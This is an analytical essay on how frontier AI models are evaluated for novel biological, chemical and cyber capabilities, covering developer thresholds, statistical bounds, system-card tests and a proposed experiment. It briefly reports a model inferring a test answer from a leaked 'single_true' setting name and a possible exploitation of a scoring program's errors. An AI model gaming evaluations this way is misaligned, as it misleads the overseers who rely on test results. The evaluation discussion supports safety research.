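Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has separate thresholds for "non-novel" and "novel" chemical and biological weapons. The non-novel threshold concerns help to people who have, for example, an undergraduate science degree. A model reaches the novel threshold if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that now limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic imagines a team with millions of dollars and several recent PhDs, and asks whether the model would let the team do work that otherwise requires one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. The potential harm must be at least comparable to that of COVID-19.

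Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has one critical level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. A model reaches that level if it gives people with low to medium resources enough help "in reference scenarios" to cause severe additional expected harm. There is no separate level for new threats.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest version | 2 (April 2025) | 3.4 (July 2026) | 3.1 (April 2026) |
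| Known harms | Help for novices | Help for people with basic training | One level for all reference scenarios |
| New harms | Help for experts | Replacing rare specialists in a well-funded team | No separate level |
| Baseline for measuring the help | Tools available in 2021 | The best AI models of 2023 | No generative AI |

All three versions appear to be in force in December 2026. OpenAI's is the oldest and the most likely to change soon. In May, OpenAI (2026) wrote that it "remains the foundation" of the company's approach, but in August the company announced a revision in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI still used the 2025 thresholds for cyberattacks when it assessed GPT-6 Astra in September, and it kept the High and Critical levels in the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). Anthropic (2026) revised its novel-weapons threshold in May to more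 closely match the threat it has in mind.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic specifies how different a threat must be from earlier ones to count as novel. OpenAI's general description of the Critical level mentions a new kind of threat "with no ready precedent", which is close to Boden's historical novelty. Anthropic mostly avoids the problem by asking whose expertise the model replaces. Google DeepMind's reference scenarios make results easier to compare between models, but they don't cover an unforeseen threat unless one of them is broad enough to include it.

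### What does a string of failures prove?

If new ideas come from rare samples, a model can fail a test many times and still be capable of succeeding. Suppose evaluators make 300 independent attempts and all of them fail. If the true chance of success per attempt is $p$, this happens with probability $(1-p)^{300}$. The highest value of $p$ that evaluators can't rule out with 95 percent confidence is the one that makes this probability 5 percent:

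$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099$$

A model that fails a task 300 times in a row could still have a success rate of about 1 percent. At that rate, someone who tried 1,000 times would expect about ten successes. In general, after $n$ failures with no successes, the true rate could still be as high as about $3/n$. Evaluators therefore need about 3,000 failures to rule out a rate of 0.1 percent and about three million to rule out one in a million.

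Even this bound assumes that the grader recognizes every success. If the grader catches only half of them, 300 apparent failures are consistent with a success rate of about 2 percent. This is a serious concern when grading new ideas, which are easier to miss than answers on a list.

The bound also applies only to the conditions evaluators tested. Three hundred samples from one prompt are independent draws, even if the model keeps repeating the same idea, but they don't show what it would do with a different prompt. If evaluators instead take ten samples from each of 30 prompts, and success depends almost entirely on the prompt, they effectively have 30 attempts, and the bound rises to nearly 10 percent.

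Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to estimate risks from a much smaller number of queries than users will send:

1. The evaluators choose a behavior and collect a sample of queries that might cause it.
2. For each query, they estimate the probability that the model shows the behavior. If the behavior is writing a specific text, they can multiply the probabilities of its tokens, which reveals very small chances without millions of samples.
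3. They look at how the highest of these probabilities grows as the number of queries increases, and extend that trend.

The average matters less than the highest values because one very effective query among a million can be enough to cause harm. If $p_n$ is roughly the highest probability to expect among $n$ queries, the trend has the form

$$-\log p_n \approx C\,n^{-k}$$

where the evaluators estimate $C$ and $k$ from their sample. To take invented numbers, suppose the highest probability is one in a million among 100 queries and one in 10,000 among 1,000 queries. In base 10, the left side has fallen from 6 to 4, so every tenfold increase in queries multiplies it by two thirds. The forecast is then about 0.2 percent for 10,000 queries, 1.7 percent for 100,000, and 6.5 percent for a million.

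These forecasts held for up to 1,000 times as many queries as the researchers had used to make them. The predicted behaviors included helping with dangerous chemistry and taking power-seeking actions.

The method is of limited use for new ideas because evaluators must describe the behavior in advance, and they can't calculate the probability of a text that nobody has written. They can partly address this by taking a harmless discovery published after the model's training ended and estimating how likely the model was to produce it. The forecast also assumes that future queries will resemble the sampled ones, but a determined group would look for more effective ones.

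### A lucky answer is useful only to someone who can recognize it

The number of tries in a test should reflect how many answers a real user could check. A user may be able to check thousands of answers if they are computer programs, but only a few if each check takes months of laboratory work.

Suppose one in 1,000 of a model's proposals would work, and a user can afford to test ten. If the user picks them at random, the chance of finding at least one that works is about 1 percent. Now suppose a screening program improves the selection, so that 3 percent of the tested proposals work. The chance rises to

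$$1 - 0.97^{10} \approx 26\%$$

even though the model's own success rate hasn't changed. Evaluators who grade only the first answer would miss most of this risk. They should give the model the tools a capable user would have, such as search, simulation, the ability to run code and specialized prediction programs, and let it choose which answers to submit.

Evaluators can overestimate a model's danger if they use an answer key to pick the best of many attempts. Users have no such key, so the result is an upper limit on what they could achieve. Evaluators can learn more by reporting both how often at least one attempt succeeds and how often an attempt chosen without the key succeeds. A large gap means that better selection tools could make the model much more dangerous without further training.

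### Who finds the distant idea?

If novelty comes from recombination, adding the right paper to a prompt once may reveal more than repeating the prompt thousands of times. Evaluators should therefore vary the source material. They could compare results with no material, papers from the same field, papers from distant fields that an expert chose for their relation to the problem, and randomly chosen papers as a control, as in PaperGym. They should also let the model search for its own material, since a user would probably do the same.

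Comparing these conditions can also show whether the model or the expert did the hard part. If a model solves a problem only when given papers an expert chose, the expert supplied part of the insight. The result then isn't good evidence that the model can replace scarce specialists, as Anthropic's threshold requires, but it could still count toward OpenAI's Critical level, which covers help for experts. If the model does equally well with papers it found itself, Anthropic's threshold becomes a much more pressing concern.

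Evaluators can test for dangerous capabilities more safely by using harmless stand-in tasks. For example, they could find a laboratory with an unpublished result that connects two harmless fields, give the model published papers from both, and ask it to predict the result. Because the result is unpublished, the model can't be recalling it from a publication, and evaluators can check the prediction against the laboratory's answer.

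A harmless stand-in task can overstate or understate a model's dangerous capabilities, though. It may overstate them if the model knows less about the dangerous subject, for instance because its developers removed some of the relevant training data. It may understate them if the stand-in is unusually hard. Testing with several stand-ins from different fields would give some idea of how much the choice of task matters.

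### What recent system cards test

A system card is a document that a company publishes about a model's abilities and safety. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes four prediction tasks for assessing the Critical level in biology, three of which use unpublished experimental data. The card includes results from a "helpful-only" version of the model, which rarely refuses requests, so refusals don't hide what the model can do.

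| What the model predicts | Astra | Helpful-only version | Threshold | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How well variants of a virus shell package (correlation) | 0.528 | – | 0.600 | 0.529 |
| How changes affect a human protein (R²) | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| How well bat coronaviruses enter animal cells, using particles that can't reproduce (combined score) | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.43 |
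| Which mutations appear in a virus of bacteria and in its host's DNA (error, so lower is better) | 13.13 | 12.58 | 9.40 | – |

Astra didn't reach any of the thresholds. OpenAI set three of them with help from a survey of 14 outside experts, says that choosing them was difficult, and expects to change them. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (October 2026) includes the same four tasks.

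Because these tasks use unpublished data, they are good tests of whether a model can go beyond what it has read. But they require the model to predict experimental results, so they mainly measure its ability to pick promising designs from a long list rather than to invent them. OpenAI points out that the human-protein task is narrower than designing something new, and argues that a low score may therefore indicate limited Critical capabilities. That is reasonable if the model has to judge its own designs, but less convincing if a user has a laboratory or a specialized program that can judge them.

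OpenAI used to test whether a model could design harmless DNA sequences that certain proteins would bind to, and compared its sequences with those from a freely available design program. Astra's sequences won 11.27 percent of the time, far below the 90 percent threshold. OpenAI retired the test because another program scored the sequences by predicting how well they would bind, so a better score could mean that the model had learned to exploit that program's errors. The decision makes sense, but it leaves the Critical biology tests in that system card without a design task.

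Another retired test had a simpler flaw. The model had to identify which proteins in a group of five bound to their target, and it wasn't supposed to know that only one did. Some earlier versions of the model inferred that there was only one from a setting whose name contained "single_true". The software around a test can reveal part of the answer even when the scientific data is secret.

EUREKA-Bench, an exploratory test described in the GPT-6.2 system card published in November, comes closer to measuring novelty directly. Turner (2026) quotes the card's description in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*. The model develops new methods for prediction tasks in biology, and OpenAI measures each method's accuracy on results the model hasn't seen and grades its novelty separately. Separate scores are a good choice because a combined score could hide a weakness in either accuracy or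 novelty. Model judges have been unreliable, so how much the novelty grade means depends on who gives it and whether they search for earlier work.

Another new test, Bio-Probe, has the model estimate how likely an experiment is to support a hypothesis. It uses 21 private results from seven academics. With so few results, only large differences between models would be meaningful. For example, if a model predicted 14 of the 21 correctly, its true accuracy could be from about 43 to 85 percent.

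Testing for novelty is easier in cybersecurity, because an attack program either works or doesn't. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a public test that gives models up to five attempts to exploit known software flaws. OpenAI suspected that the score was inflated, because in one case the model had failed to exploit the flaw it was given and then succeeded by recalling a different one. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a replacement test with 20 more recently published flaws. While working on these, Astra also found and exploited two flaws that nobody had reported. OpenAI's experts then had the model attack a well-protected browser and operating system, where it found more unknown flaws and exploited them.

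This is much stronger evidence than a high score on a stand-in task, and OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. It gave both GPT-6.2 models the same rating in November but kept them at High for biology and chemistry, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). The ratings may differ partly because new attacks on software are much easier to test for.

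### A new attack that breaks no standard

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, a family of encryption methods meant to resist quantum computers. An internal Claude model had found the results. One paper describes a new attack, and the other three support the security of some lattice systems. The Record reported in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (December 2026) that the proofs had passed a check in Lean.

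The main result is a quantum algorithm that solves certain lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time. The number of steps then grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size $n$, but much more slowly than an exponential such as $2^n$. An example is

$$n^{\log_2 n}$$

At $n = 1{,}024$, this is $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$ steps, which is far fewer than $2^{1024}$ but still far too many to carry out. This example only illustrates the term, and the real attack has its own formula, but the example shows how an algorithm can be a major theoretical advance without being a practical threat.

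In *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (November 2026), the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, found that the attack doesn't break ML-KEM or ML-DSA, the US standards for exchanging keys and signing messages. The group expected the attack to improve and advised organizations to keep moving to quantum-resistant encryption. On December 3, the US standards agency NIST said it remained confident in its standards.

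Lean settled only whether the proofs were correct. People who knew the literature and the standards had to judge whether the results were new and what they meant for real systems. A single score for "dangerous novelty" would have hidden that the attack was new and correct but didn't break the main standards.

The panel's expectation that the attack will improve also matters, because a new idea can be harmless when it first appears and become dangerous once other people or models build on it. Evaluators who ask only whether today's output would cause harm will tend to underestimate such ideas. They should also record which later improvements would make an idea dangerous, so that someone can watch for them.

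As with the CRISPR-like enzymes, a prior-art search would miss unpublished work, and some discoveries in cryptography stay secret. In the same week, US officials urged a faster switch to new encryption because of unpublished discoveries about the cryptography in use today. Britain's cybersecurity agency said these discoveries were separate from Anthropic's work, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (The Record, December 2026).

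### A comparison on a harmless task

In the experiments so far, researchers have not varied temperature, source material and the number of tries together, then checked the results against prior art and built some of them. They could do this with a harmless design task that uses 20 everyday problems, such as keeping vegetables cool without electricity or watering plants during a vacation. These problems have a large patent record, and a workshop could build many of the solutions cheaply.

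The model should be an open-weight one, because several leading models don't let users change the temperature. The experiment would use every combination of the following:

- **Temperature:** close to 0, 1, and 1.5.
- **Source material:** none, descriptions of similar products, descriptions of distant things that an expert chose because they might help, and descriptions of distant things drawn at random. The descriptions would have the same length, and every prompt would ask for a new idea in the same words.
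- **Number of tries:** 1, 10 and 100, with one idea chosen from each set.

The researchers would then take these steps:

1. The model generates 100 ideas for each problem under each of the 12 combinations of temperature and material, for a total of 24,000.
2. A fixed selection program picks one idea from the first ten and one from all 100. The first idea by itself serves as the single try. The researchers also draw one of the 100 at random, to measure how much the selection program contributes.
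3. Someone who doesn't know the purpose of the study rewrites the chosen ideas in a common format and removes any mention of the source material.
4. Three engineers rate each idea for originality and usefulness without knowing where it came from. The set also includes ideas written by people.
5. Professional searchers spend the same amount of time looking for prior art on every idea. The researchers mix in some old inventions described in new words, to measure how often the search misses one.
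6. A workshop builds two ideas from each of the 36 combinations, chosen at random, and measures how well they work. Other engineers, still blind to the source, then rate the results again.

Evaluators need to build some of the ideas, because the model-written research ideas from 2024 lost their lead over human-written ones after researchers carried them out. Randomly choosing which ideas to build avoids selecting ones whose high ratings were partly luck and which would look worse afterwards for that reason alone.

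With three choices per combination, the engineers would rate 720 ideas from the main experiment, or 240 for each temperature. If the average ratings of individual ideas have a standard deviation of about 1.3 points on a ten-point scale, the difference between two temperatures has a standard error of

$$1.3 \times \sqrt{\frac{1}{240} + \frac{1}{240}} \approx 0.12$$

The experiment could then reliably detect a difference of about a third of a point. This estimate assumes the ideas are independent, which is a little optimistic because ideas chosen from the same set of 100 may overlap. A comparison of two single combinations, with 20 ideas each, would detect only differences of more than about 1.2 points. The researchers should therefore decide in advance which few comparisons matter most.

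| Result | Most likely explanation | What safety evaluators should do |
|---|---|---|
| Single ideas are more original at higher temperatures, and the search confirms it | Random sampling supplies some of the novelty | Take large samples at several temperatures |
| Temperature doesn't change single ideas, but the best of 100 improves | Sampling supplies variety, and selection makes use of it | Allow many tries and include realistic checking tools |
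| Chosen distant material beats random material | The relation between the fields matters | Test many sources and record who chose them |
| Chosen and random material do equally well, and both beat no material | Fresh content helps, or the model can connect almost anything | Vary the material widely, since users may not need an expert to choose it |
| Neither temperature nor material matters | The model's learned distribution and the problem itself matter most | Spread the tries over many different problems and prompts |
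| Ratings rise, but the search and the workshop find no improvement | The ideas only sound more original | Don't rely on ratings of proposals |

Several of these could be true at once. For example, material from distant fields might help only when there are many tries, because most connections fail and someone has to find the few that work. A safety test that varied only the material or only the number of tries would then give false reassurance.

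Extra tries should add almost nothing at a temperature near zero, so if they help, something else in the setup is varying. Researchers should repeat the comparisons of material and number of tries on leading models before applying the results to them, because the open-weight model may be weaker at connecting distant ideas or judging which ones would work.
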